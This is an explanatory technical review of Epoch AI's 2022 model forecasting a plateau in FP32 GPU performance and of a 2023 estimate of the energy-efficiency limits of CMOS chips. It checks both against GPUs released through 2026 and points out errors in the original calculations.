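# Epoch's model of physical limits to GPU performance and energy efficiency

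## What the 2022 forecast predicts and the equation behind it

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, and the same parallel layout later made them the standard hardware for training and running AI systems. GPUs have become faster for decades, largely because manufacturers kept shrinking the transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, but a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. Because of this limit, *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, predicts that GPUs of the present kind will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second (a hundred trillion to a quadrillion). The study was published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

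### What the forecast measures

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip can do per second. Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths, such as FP32, which takes 32 bits, FP16, which takes 16, and FP4, which takes 4. Shorter formats are less precise, but each operation uses fewer of the chip's resources, so the chip can do more of them. A GPU does its ordinary arithmetic in cores, thousands of small units that work in parallel. Since 2017 NVIDIA, the dominant maker of GPUs, has also included tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the main operation in AI.

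Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast peak FP32 FLOP/s for a single chip, excluding its tensor cores. "Peak" is the theoretical speed with every core busy all the time. AI training typically reaches 20% to 70% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

The 2022 model does not forecast energy efficiency, though people often describe it that way. Efficiency is FLOP/s per watt, or equivalently operations per joule (FLOP/J), and a faster chip can be less efficient than a slower one. NVIDIA lists the SXM version of its H100, an AI chip released in 2022, at 67 trillion FP32 FLOP/s and up to 700 watts, and the NVL version at 60 trillion and up to 400 watts. At those ratings, the NVL does over 50% more arithmetic per joule. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, deals separately with the limit on efficiency;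 CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. The 2022 model also does not forecast FLOP/$, the number of operations that a dollar buys over a chip's working life.

### From 1,948 GPUs to two features

One part of the model relates a GPU's speed to its physical features, and the other projects how those features change from year to year until they reach a limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted both parts to data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Most of these are general-purpose and gaming products, not the chips that AI laboratories buy. The data build on *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019), which gathered public specifications of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA products. The data start in 2006 because Epoch AI had dropped older chips in an earlier study of GPU prices, as they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs and their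 performance figures were hard to verify.

The dataset has about 150 features, of which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu judged 21 plausibly relevant to speed. They removed those whose correlation with FLOP/s lay between -0.5 and 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary, which left 16. Nine of these had the steady trend over time that a forecast needs. Finally, they considered whether each feature had a causal link to speed and dropped three more: the number of transistors (a consequence of their size), the number of compute units (groups of cores) and the number of shading units.

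They left out shading units because they mistakenly took them to be specialised parts for visual effects, with no bearing on FLOP/s. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA merged its separate shaders into one pool of general processing cores in 2006. The mistake probably did little harm, because the model kept the number of cores, which carries much the same information.

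Six features remained: the number of cores, process size, the chip's clock speed, and the size, clock speed and bandwidth of its memory. Process size is the "nanometre" label manufacturers give each generation of their production technology. It no longer matches any single dimension of the transistor, but process size and transistor size have shrunk together closely enough for Hobbhahn and Besiroglu to use the first as a stand-in for the second.

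To choose among combinations of the six, they used the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC. It rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for every extra parameter:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the model. A lower BIC is better. The penalty for extra parameters guards against overfitting, in which a complicated model fits the noise in past data and then predicts badly. The table gives the BIC beside r-squared, the share of the variation in speed (on a logarithmic scale) that each model accounts for.

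| Features in the model | r-squared | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 0.475 | 1,343 |
| Process size | 0.508 | 2,708 |
| Cores | 0.936 | −1,281 |
| Cores and clock speed | 0.947 | −1,218 |
| Cores and process size | 0.950 | −1,753 |
| All six | 0.968 | −1,665 |

The model with cores and process size has the lowest BIC score, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu kept those two features. The comparison is not entirely fair, because BIC scores are only comparable between models of the same data, and the dataset lacks clock speeds for about half the GPUs. Any model that includes clock speed therefore uses about half the sample, which roughly halves the size of its score. In the first two rows, clock speed and process size fit about equally well on their own, yet one score is twice the other. The six-feature model scores nearly as well as the chosen model with half the data, and it would probably have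 scored best if all the models had used the same data.

The model uses only transistor size and number of cores because the six features are so closely correlated that adding more of them widens the error on every coefficient. A model with two terms is also easier to interpret, and it is easier to see how physics might limit transistor size or the number of cores than a mixture of six specifications.

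### The fitted equation

The performance model that came out of this is one line:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.0674 + 0.9186 × log10(cores) − 0.3970 × log10(process size in nm)

Because every variable in the equation is in logarithms, the coefficients describe proportional changes. Doubling the number of cores at a fixed process size raises the predicted speed by 89%, and halving the process size at a fixed number of cores raises it by 32%.

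The H100 is a fair test of the equation because it came out after the data end. NVIDIA gives the SXM version 16,896 FP32 cores and a manufacturing process named "4N", which goes into the equation as 4 nm. The logarithm of 16,896 is 4.228 and that of 4 is 0.602, so the right-hand side is 10.067 + 3.884 − 0.239 = 13.712, or about 5.2e13 FLOP/s. The official figure is 6.7e13, so the prediction is too low by a little under a quarter. Using 5 nm instead of 4 would give 4.7e13, so the vagueness of the process label matters little here.

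Most of the gap comes from clock speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that a core can do two operations, a multiplication and an addition, in each tick of the chip's clock. Peak FP32 speed is therefore, almost by definition, twice the number of cores times the clock speed. For the H100, the official figure implies a clock speed of 1.98 GHz (billion ticks per second), while the equation's answer corresponds to 1.52 GHz.

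The number of cores alone reaches an r-squared of 0.936, which is unsurprising because manufacturers calculate peak performance by multiplying the number of cores by clock speed. This suggests that process size is largely a proxy for clock speed, since little else can change peak performance when the number of cores is fixed. Sun and colleagues found that clock speeds rise as process size shrinks, and that GPU clocks tripled from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. That is close to the equation's prediction, which rises by a factor of 2.8 if the number of cores is fixed and process size shrinks from 90 nm, the process of NVIDIA's early datacentre GPUs, to 7 nm.

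Sun and colleagues call clock speed the most important driver of GPU performance, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treat it as minor, arguing that it has barely risen for many years. The tripling in clock speed is not minor, but it is small compared with the growth in the number of cores, which increased about 28-fold between 2006 and 2019 on the fitted trend. Leaving out a separate term for clock speed therefore seems defensible, though it leads to prediction errors like the one for the H100.

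### How much of the growth comes from smaller transistors

The second part of the model gives the yearly trends. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. The number of cores in a typical GPU grew by 0.1113 OOM a year, or 29%, and process size fell by 0.0633 OOM, or 14%. Multiplying each trend by its coefficient gives the growth in speed:

0.9186 × 0.1113 + 0.3970 × 0.0633 = 0.102 + 0.025 = 0.127 OOM a year

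That is 34% a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years. This is close to the doubling time of 2.31 years that Epoch AI had measured directly from the speeds of 470 GPUs. The 2022 forecast is about the fastest chips, which have improved more slowly, doubling every 2.69 years, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted separate trends for them.

Process size accounts for only 0.025 of the 0.127, about a fifth. This is consistent with the forecast's premise that progress ends when transistors stop shrinking, because smaller transistors also make room for more cores, and that gain appears in the equation's term for cores.

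Other figures from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu allow a rough correction. Transistors per chip doubled every 2.68 years and cores every 2.70 years, so the number of transistors per core stayed about the same. The average die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, roughly doubled in area over a decade, which accounts for 0.03 OOM a year of the growth in transistors. The other 0.08 OOM or so must have come from packing transistors more densely. If we attribute that part of the growth in cores to miniaturisation, in addition to its own term, its share of the total rises from a fifth to about four fifths.

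Process size would imply an even larger share, but it is partly a marketing label, so actual transistor counts are a safer guide. A transistor's area shrinks with the square of its width, so if process size halves every 4.76 years, area halves every 2.38 years. (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu give 3.23 years, apparently by mistake.) By this estimate, density grew faster than the number of cores.

### Correlation, causes and the missing tensor cores

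The number of cores and process size have a correlation of -0.64 across the dataset, and a regression has trouble separating the effects of two variables that usually change together. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu warn that their estimates "might not reflect the true coefficients" and should not be interpreted causally.

An error in how the model divides performance gains between smaller transistors and additional cores hardly matters for predicting the next few years. If transistors keep shrinking while the number of cores keeps rising, the predicted total will still be right. The error matters more at the end of the forecast, when the model assumes that transistors stop shrinking but the number of cores keeps rising for a few years. No period in the data looks like that. The forecast then depends on the coefficient for cores alone, and one cannot tell from the regression whether a core made from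 fewer transistors would still add 0.92 of its proportional share.

Excluding tensor cores limits what the forecast can be used for, because they do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. The reason for using FP32 on ordinary cores is its long, consistent record, whereas tensor cores appeared only four years before the data end. The H100 has 528 tensor cores. According to Epoch AI, it is about 7 times as fast in TF32 (a 19-bit format for tensor cores) as in plain FP32, 15 times as fast in FP16 and 30 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Its FP16 speed is 9.9e14 FLOP/s, so a chip from 2022 was already at the top of the range that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu gave for the 2030s. This doesn't contradict their forecast, which covers only FP32 on ordinary cores.

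Leaving out tensor cores also lowers the estimated rate of progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, counting tensor cores wherever a chip had them, and found that speed doubled every 1.67 years in FP32 and every 1.43 years in FP16, compared with 2.4 years in the 2022 equation. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the study covered only datacentre chips and counted TF32 as FP32. Some of the extra speed also came from changes that are hard to repeat, since manufacturers can introduce tensor cores only once and 4-bit formats leave little room to reduce precision further.

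Tensor cores are made of transistors, so a halt to miniaturisation would slow their improvement too. Excluding them mainly affects the predicted maximum performance. If the H100's ratio of 15 still held at the limit, a chip with 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in FP32 would do about 1.5e15 to 1.5e16 in FP16, and the FP16 range is the relevant one for estimating how much computing AI developers will have.

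## The two limits that produce the plateau, and how they have held up

In the fitted equation, more cores and smaller transistors always give a faster GPU. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu produce the plateau by adding two limits, one on how small a transistor can get and one on how few transistors can make up a core.

### How small a transistor can get

Published estimates of the smallest possible transistor range from 0.5 to 3 nm, partly because they concern different parts of it. The gate is the part that switches the current on and off. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats about every 0.5 nm, which sets a floor for the gate's length, but a 2010 paper put the practical minimum at 3 nm. A paper from 2000 put the minimum thickness of the insulating layer under the gate at 1.3 nm, with 0.7 nm for an ideal barrier and 0.6 nm for the roughness of its surfaces. Most recent chips use FinFETs, transistors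 in which the current runs through a thin upright fin, and in 2020 researchers built a prototype with a fin about 0.7 nm wide.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treat 0.7 nm as a hard boundary. They expect mass production to stop short of it, because a laboratory prototype may be too unreliable to manufacture, and because heat and interference limit how closely transistors can be packed. Another obstacle is quantum tunnelling, in which electrons leak through barriers that are too thin. They put the limit from tunnelling at 1 to 3 nm.

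They express this uncertainty as a log-normal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm) with mu = 0 and sigma = 0.5, shifted up by 0.5 nm:

smallest size in nm = 0.5 + e^(0.5z), where z is a draw from a standard bell curve

The median is 1.5 nm. About 90% of draws fall between 0.9 and 2.8 nm, and fewer than one in a thousand falls below 0.7 nm.

The date of the limit is not very sensitive to this choice. Process size halves every 4.76 years on the historical trend, so a limit of 0.75 nm instead of 1.5 nm would delay the end of miniaturisation by only that long. The full range of published estimates, from 3 nm down to 0.5 nm, corresponds to a range of about 12 years.

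### How few transistors can make a core

Once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of fixed size can't hold any more, so designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each. GPUs in the dataset have between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and those used for large AI experiments have between 2.6 and 12 million. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu guess that the limit lies between 600,000 and 2.6 million, since designers of AI chips have probably not tried to minimise the number of transistors per core. Their distribution is again log-normal, with a median of 1.35 million and about 5% of its probability below the historical minimum of 600,000.

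This limit has much weaker support than the one on transistor size because the historical minimum is not a physical constraint. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that designers might go below it once they can no longer rely on miniaturisation. Halving the minimum would allow twice as many cores, which would raise the plateau by 89% under the fitted equation.

Recent GPUs have moved away from this limit. NVIDIA's specifications for its top gaming cards imply 2.7 million transistors per core for the RTX 3090 (2020) and 4.2 million for the RTX 5090 (2025). The ratio counts every transistor on the chip, including those in tensor cores and in the cache, which is fast memory beside the cores. The largest cache on these cards grew 16-fold between the two models. The ratio can therefore rise without each FP32 core needing more transistors, and a designer who cared only about FP32 could presumably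 reverse much of the rise.

### The simulation and its two kinks

With the limits in place, the two features follow these rules:

process size = the larger of (historical trend, smallest possible size)

cores = the smaller of (historical trend, transistors on the chip ÷ fewest transistors per core)

The published formula takes the larger value for both features, which makes sense only for process size. Because the forecast concerns the fastest GPUs, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used quantile regression, which fits a line near the edge of the data instead of through the middle. For process size, they chose the line with 5% of GPUs below it. For cores, they fitted lines at the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles. These lines have different slopes, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had no strong reason to prefer one, so they picked among them at random.

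They then ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing a new value for both limits and a new trend for cores. In every projection, growth slows when transistors reach their smallest size, at a median date of 2030, and stops when cores reach theirs, at a median date of 2033. The plateau lies between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s. The three-year gap is roughly as expected, since going from 2.6 million transistors per core to 1.35 million takes 2.6 years if the number of cores grows by 29% a year.

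Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assume that GPUs stay roughly the same size, but do not otherwise explain how the model sets the number of transistors on the chip at the limit. Running the fitted equation backwards gives an estimate. At 1.5 nm, a speed of 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s corresponds to between 23,000 and 280,000 cores, or 31 to 377 billion transistors at 1.35 million per core. This is surprisingly few, since the RTX 5090 already has 92 billion on a process that NVIDIA labels 4 nm. If density were inversely proportional to the square of the label, a chip of the same area at 1.5 nm would hold about 660 billion transistors, and the equation would put its speed at 1.7e15 FLOP/s. Either the plateau is too low on the model's own premises, or it depends on density growing more slowly than this.

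The missing step may also explain why the model's projections, taken literally, have ordinary GPUs ending up faster than the best ones. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model for the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, the kinks came later, in 2034 and 2039, and the plateau was higher, at 3e14 to 5e15. They attribute this to faster improvement in median GPUs (doubling every 2.34 years, against 2.69 for top GPUs), because progress at the top has already become harder and the rest are catching up. They therefore consider the median projection an overestimate.

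This explains the different slopes but not the different plateaus. The physical limits are the same in both cases, so the speed at the limit should be too. The model may extrapolate the number of transistors over time and hold it fixed once miniaturisation ends, so that a later end would produce a bigger chip. Whatever the cause, the level of the plateau depends on the choice of trend as well as on physics, and that choice changes it by a factor of three to five.

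In a third run, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treated FinFETs separately from the older flat transistors. FinFETs have shrunk faster, so the limits came earlier, but the data included so few FinFETs that the researchers considered this mild evidence at most.

### Process size is a label

The model applies an atomic limit to process size, which is a product label. Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is an obvious alternative that anyone can calculate from published specifications. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu argue that the label has tracked the transistor's smallest dimension closely enough to serve as a proxy for it. They add that the smallest dimension may not be a better measure than the label, because the transistor's larger dimensions can keep shrinking after the smallest has reached its limit.

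The reply is reasonable for the period they studied, but the label has become less reliable since. NVIDIA calls the process behind the RTX 5090 4 nm, while TechPowerUp's *MSI GeForce RTX 5090 Suprim SOC Review* calls it 5 nm. The chip has 123 million transistors per square millimetre, so the average transistor occupies a square about 90 nm wide. Going by the labels, density should have quadrupled between the RTX 3090's 8 nm process and the RTX 4090's 4 nm process, but it rose 2.8-fold. The shortfall was larger when TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips, moved from 5 nm to 3 nm. Those labels imply a 2.8-fold increase, but the densest chips gained about 35%. On-chip memory cells, which take up a growing share of chip area, are shrinking even more slowly. TSMC and Intel expect their 2 nm generation to increase the density of these cells by less than 20%.

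The dates in the chip industry's joint forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, have also slipped. Its 2022 edition predicted that basic dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028. An earlier edition predicted a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm in 2028, but the roadmap now gives 2033 for 8 nm and 2034 for 7 nm. TSMC is already producing "2 nm" chips in volume. At the historical rate, the label would fall from 2 nm to the model's median limit of 1.5 nm in about two years, when the wires would still be several times further apart than 1.5 nm.

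The first kink is therefore a poor guide to when transistors will reach the limit set by the size of atoms. Slower shrinking postpones that limit but also slows progress until then, so the delays don't clearly favour a more optimistic forecast.

The roadmap attributes part of the delay to new techniques that made smaller dimensions less urgent. For example, manufacturers can move a chip's power wiring to its back, which makes each circuit smaller without shrinking any critical dimension. This supports a broader objection to the forecast, that new ideas will arrive when miniaturisation ends. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu reply that the industry has invested so much in present transistors that any alternative would need a lot of time and money to catch up, and that transistor size constrains some alternatives too. Another reason they give for pessimism is that research budgets can't grow exponentially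 forever and ideas may be getting harder to find. They claim little expertise in alternative designs and forecast only the current kind of GPU.

### Larger, multiple and stacked dies

The model also excludes growth in chip size. A GPU ten times larger could hold ten times as many cores without any change to the transistors. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu give three reasons for leaving this out.

Epoch argues that the growth in cores already accounts for larger dies, because the number of cores has risen faster than transistors have shrunk. This argument relies on Epoch's mistaken halving time for transistor area, but the conclusion still holds with actual transistor counts, which show density growing more slowly than the number of cores.

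They also argue that a larger GPU costs more, so it doesn't provide more computing per dollar. That is a fair point about the economics, but the forecast is about speed per chip.

Finally, they cite Pollack's rule, under which a processor's performance grows with the square root of its size, so a die ten times as large would be only about three times as fast. This is the weakest of the three, because the rule describes what happens when designers make a single core more complex, whereas GPU designers add more cores. The fitted equation gives a factor of 8.3 for ten times as many cores. The RTX 5090's die is 23% larger than the RTX 4090's, and its peak speed is 27% higher, while the rule predicts 11%.

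A single die can't grow tenfold because the machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA's largest GPUs have often come close to that limit. Since 2024 NVIDIA has joined two dies with a fast connection and sold them as one GPU. In the 2010s it also put two dies on one board, but the link between them was relatively slow.

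Manufacturers could also stack layers of transistors, which the forecast doesn't account for. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mention an estimate that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works without too much overhead for wiring and power. They also mention an Intel projection of 1e15 FLOP/s around 2030, which is at the very top of their own range.

### GPUs released since 2022

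Several GPUs have already passed 1e14 FLOP/s, the bottom of the predicted plateau. The table gives official FP32 speeds without tensor cores or AMD's equivalent, matrix cores. The figures come from NVIDIA's specifications for the RTX 5090, its GB200 page (which lists 160 trillion FLOP/s for a pair of Blackwell GPUs), its Vera Rubin page, and AMD's datasheet for its Instinct GPUs.

| GPU | Year | FP32 FLOP/s | Dies with cores | FP32 FLOP/s per die |
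|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 2022 | 6.7e13 | 1 | 6.7e13 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1.63e14 | 8 | 2.0e13 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (in GB200) | 2024 | 8.0e13 | 2 | 4.0e13 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 2025 | 1.05e14 | 1 | 1.05e14 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 1.57e14 | 8 | 2.0e13 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 1.30e14 | 2 | 6.5e13 |

Packaging explains most of these results. Rubin combines two dies with a total of 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and neither die alone would reach 1e14. AMD spreads its cores over eight smaller dies, and its figures also depend on how it counts operations. Multiplying the MI300X's 19,456 cores by its 2.1 GHz clock speed and the usual two operations per tick gives 8.2e13, half of AMD's official figure, which implies four operations per tick.

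The RTX 5090 is the exception, exceeding 1e14 with a single die of 750 square millimetres and two operations per core per tick. The fitted equation, which has no separate term for clock speed, would give it only 6.5e13, and the card's high clock speed of 2.4 GHz helps explain the difference. Its performance rules out the lowest part of the predicted range, but a plateau of several times 1e14 is still possible.

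The RTX 5090 also offers a rare test of the forecast's central premise, because NVIDIA built it on the same process as the RTX 4090. The transistors were no smaller, but NVIDIA increased the number of cores by 33%. The equation predicts that this would raise speed by 30%, and the actual gain was 27%, so the coefficient for cores held up well. But the gain required 23% more silicon and 28% more power, and speed per watt did not improve. The RTX 4090, which used a newer process than the RTX 3090, was 2.3 times as fast on a slightly smaller die. Over both steps, speed doubled about every 2.8 years, close to the forecast's 2.69 years, but most of the progress came with the smaller transistors.

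NVIDIA's datacentre chips show even less progress on this measure. A Rubin die does about as much FP32 arithmetic on ordinary cores as the H100's single die did four years earlier. NVIDIA used the additional transistors for other purposes, and FP16 speed per die doubled over the same period, from 1e15 to 2e15 FLOP/s. The flat FP32 speed is therefore not evidence that NVIDIA has reached a physical limit.

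Del Sozzo and colleagues count tensor cores and ordinary cores together because the two compete for space on the chip, so designers can trade one for the other. Their FP32 doubling time of 1.67 years means growth of 51% a year, compared with 28% in Epoch AI's data on machine-learning hardware. They attribute the gap to counting the cores together and to Epoch AI's wider selection of about 170 devices, many rarely used for AI. They also count a GPU with two dies as one chip, so their trend includes gains from packaging that the 2022 model excludes.

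The faster trend is more relevant to the computing power available to AI developers, and it shows no plateau up to 2025. But Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that it will continue at the same rate. Much of the growth came from lower precision and multiple dies, which they regard as short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns. The power draw of NVIDIA's best datacentre GPU also rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

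## How much energy each operation must use

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2022 model has no term for energy. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so power or cooling could in principle stop progress before the size of atoms does. Replying to readers, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu explained that they had considered an energy limit but left it implicit because most estimates of it gave much the same predictions as the limits on transistor size. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* calculates the energy limit directly.

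Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu count two uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt. The calculation is for 4-bit operations, which need the least energy. Each quantity has a range, and the last column below gives the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

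| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (J) | 3e-20 | 1e-18 | 1.7e-19 |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance (farads per metre) | 2e-11 | 2e-10 | 6.3e-11 |
| Average wire length (nm) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

### Switching transistors

The energy per switch starts from the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9e-21 joules. (The paper prints 4e-21, which is kT without the ln 2, but its result does not depend on this figure.)

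Random heat would flip the bit in a transistor working at the Landauer limit about half the time, making it useless. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place, so a reliable switch needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer limit. Published estimates of this energy run from 3e-20 to 6e-19 joules, and Ho and colleagues extended the top of the range to 1e-18. The low end looks too optimistic, because by this formula a switch with a barrier of 3e-20 joules fails about once in 1,400 operations, while one in the middle of the range fails less than once in 1e18. Switching a gate in today's chips takes at least 1e-16 joules.

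Epoch based its range for the number of transistor switches per operation on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during any one operation, giving a minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, all of them switching. The factor of ten comes from the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of those are used for FP16, that is about ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

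### Charging wires

Every time a signal changes, the chip must charge or discharge a wire. In a 2004 study of a processor, wires accounted for about half of the switching energy. Their share has probably grown since, because smaller transistors need less energy, while a metre of wire has about the same capacitance at any scale.

Wire capacitance stayed at about 2e-10 farads per metre from 2007 to 2022, and the industry roadmap projects no improvement for 15 years. Better insulation between wires could reduce it by a factor of four at most, so the tenfold reduction at the bottom of the range is generous.

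Ho and colleagues assume the average wire is five times as long as the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. They get this ratio from the H100, where wires of about 240 nm per transistor would account for the chip's 700 watts and the pitch is about 48 nm. They attribute all the chip's power to wires, which overstates the wires' length, but they also assume 1 volt instead of today's 0.7, which understates it. The upper end of the range uses the roadmap's projected 2037 pitch of 38 nm. The lower end uses 2.5 nm, five times the smallest gate that silicon's crystal pattern allows.

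Voltage matters most because energy use rises with its square. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its current when on would then be only about four times its current when off, too small a difference for complex circuits to work reliably. The model's voltage range therefore starts at 0.1 volts and ends at 0.6, the roadmap's projection.

Transistors also leak some current while they are off. Eighty billion older flat transistors, the number of transistors in an H100, would waste 520 watts this way. The same number of the least leaky FinFETs would waste about 0.01 watts, and the theoretical minimum is several hundred times lower still. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of their model, though they acknowledge that this is safe only if the voltage stays high enough.

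### The ceiling on efficiency

With every quantity at its middle value, the two terms are almost equal:

switching: 1.7e-19 × 300 = 5.2e-17 J

wires: 6.3e-11 × 4.9e-8 × 300 × 0.06 = 5.5e-17 J

Using the middle values, the total is 1.07e-16 joules per operation, or 9.3e15 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7e15 FLOP/J, about half as much. Their result is lower because the larger of two uncertain terms dominates their sum. Suppose that switching uses ten times its middle value and wires use a tenth of theirs. These deviations would cancel if the terms were multiplied, but they are added, so the total is about five times higher than with the middle values. Random draws often produce such mismatches, and each one lowers the efficiency.

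The formula for the wire term uses the square of the voltage, but the published range for that term alone, 1.5e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP/J, is what you get by multiplying by the voltage itself. Using the square gives 2.4e13 to 1.3e19 FLOP/J. The error seems to affect only the printed range. Without the square, even the middle values would give a total of 3.6e15 FLOP/J, and random draws would lower that further. The published result is higher, at 4.7e15 FLOP/J, so the simulation must have used the square.

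To compare the ceiling with existing chips, Ho and colleagues converted it to FP16. The number of steps in ordinary multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, so they assumed that an operation with four times as many bits needs 16 times the energy. That puts the FP16 ceiling at 2.9e14 FLOP/J. The H100 does about 1e15 FP16 operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4e12 FLOP/J, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation of uncertainty is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the possible improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

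### When chips would reach it

Ho and colleagues give no date for reaching the ceiling, but they cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings, would take 21 years, until about 2043.

More recent data suggest faster progress. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), efficiency doubles about every two years. The most efficient chip at FP16 was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1e12 FLOP/J. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which lists research up to September 2026, still gives an improvement rate of roughly 40% a year.

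NVIDIA's Rubin is a newer starting point. NVIDIA lists it at 4e15 operations per second in FP16 and 3.5e16 in FP4. Its power rating has reportedly risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. The FP4 figure can be compared with the original ceiling without converting between formats.

| Starting point | FLOP/J | Headroom | Ceiling at a 2.7-year doubling | Ceiling at 40% a year |
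|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 (2022) | 1.4e12 | 207 | 2043 | 2038 |
| Meta MTIA, FP16 (2024) | 2.1e12 | 140 | 2043 | 2039 |
| Rubin, FP16 (2026) | 1.7e12 | 170 | 2046 | 2041 |
| Rubin, FP4 (2026) | 1.5e13 | 310 | 2048 | 2043 |

At the faster rate, the factor-of-five uncertainty in the ceiling moves each date by about five years in either direction. The rate is also uncertain. In the four years between the H100 and Rubin, NVIDIA's FP16 efficiency rose by only about a fifth, while its 8-bit efficiency rose about 2.7-fold. NVIDIA has concentrated on shorter number formats, so the date depends partly on which format is used.

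All these central dates fall after 2033, the median year in which growth stops in the 2022 model. At the energy ceiling, a 700-watt chip could do 2e17 FP16 operations per second, over ten times the top of the 2022 model's plateau when that is converted to FP16. The speed forecast therefore seems to have lost little accuracy by leaving out energy.

### Precision, voltage and memory

Rubin's published speeds offer a rough test of the assumption that energy per operation falls with the square of the number of bits. If it does, halving the number of bits should make a chip four times as fast at the same power. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The H100 is also only twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. This is weak evidence about energy, since designers decide how much of the chip each format gets. But there is also a physical reason to expect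 smaller savings, since the energy needed to move a number grows in proportion to its bits, not their square.

If the savings were only proportional, the same FP4 ceiling would imply an FP16 ceiling four times higher, with over 800-fold headroom above the H100. That would be too optimistic, because the FP4 ceiling omits most of the energy needed to move data. Ho and colleagues based their wire lengths on the arithmetic units and left out the much longer routes to memory.

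Epoch lists the energy needed to read one bit from a GPU's main memory as about 5e-12 joules, so reading a 16-bit number takes 8e-11. That is over 100 times what the H100 uses for an average operation, so the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. At the model's efficiency limit, an FP4 operation would take 2e-16 joules, while reading a 4-bit number from today's memory would take 2e-11. A chip would have to use each number about 100,000 times before arithmetic took as much energy as reading memory. Unless memory improves too, real workloads will stop gaining efficiency long before arithmetic reaches its limit.

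GPUs account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a significant share of the rest goes to cooling. Cooling needs should fall as chips produce less heat per operation, but the energy used by networks and other equipment may not fall as quickly.

The assumption about voltage is also optimistic. Ho and colleagues cite a study arguing that practical transistors need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 is needed to keep leakage down and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Using 0.5 volts with the other middle values would reduce the ceiling from 9.3e15 to 3.5e15 FLOP/J.

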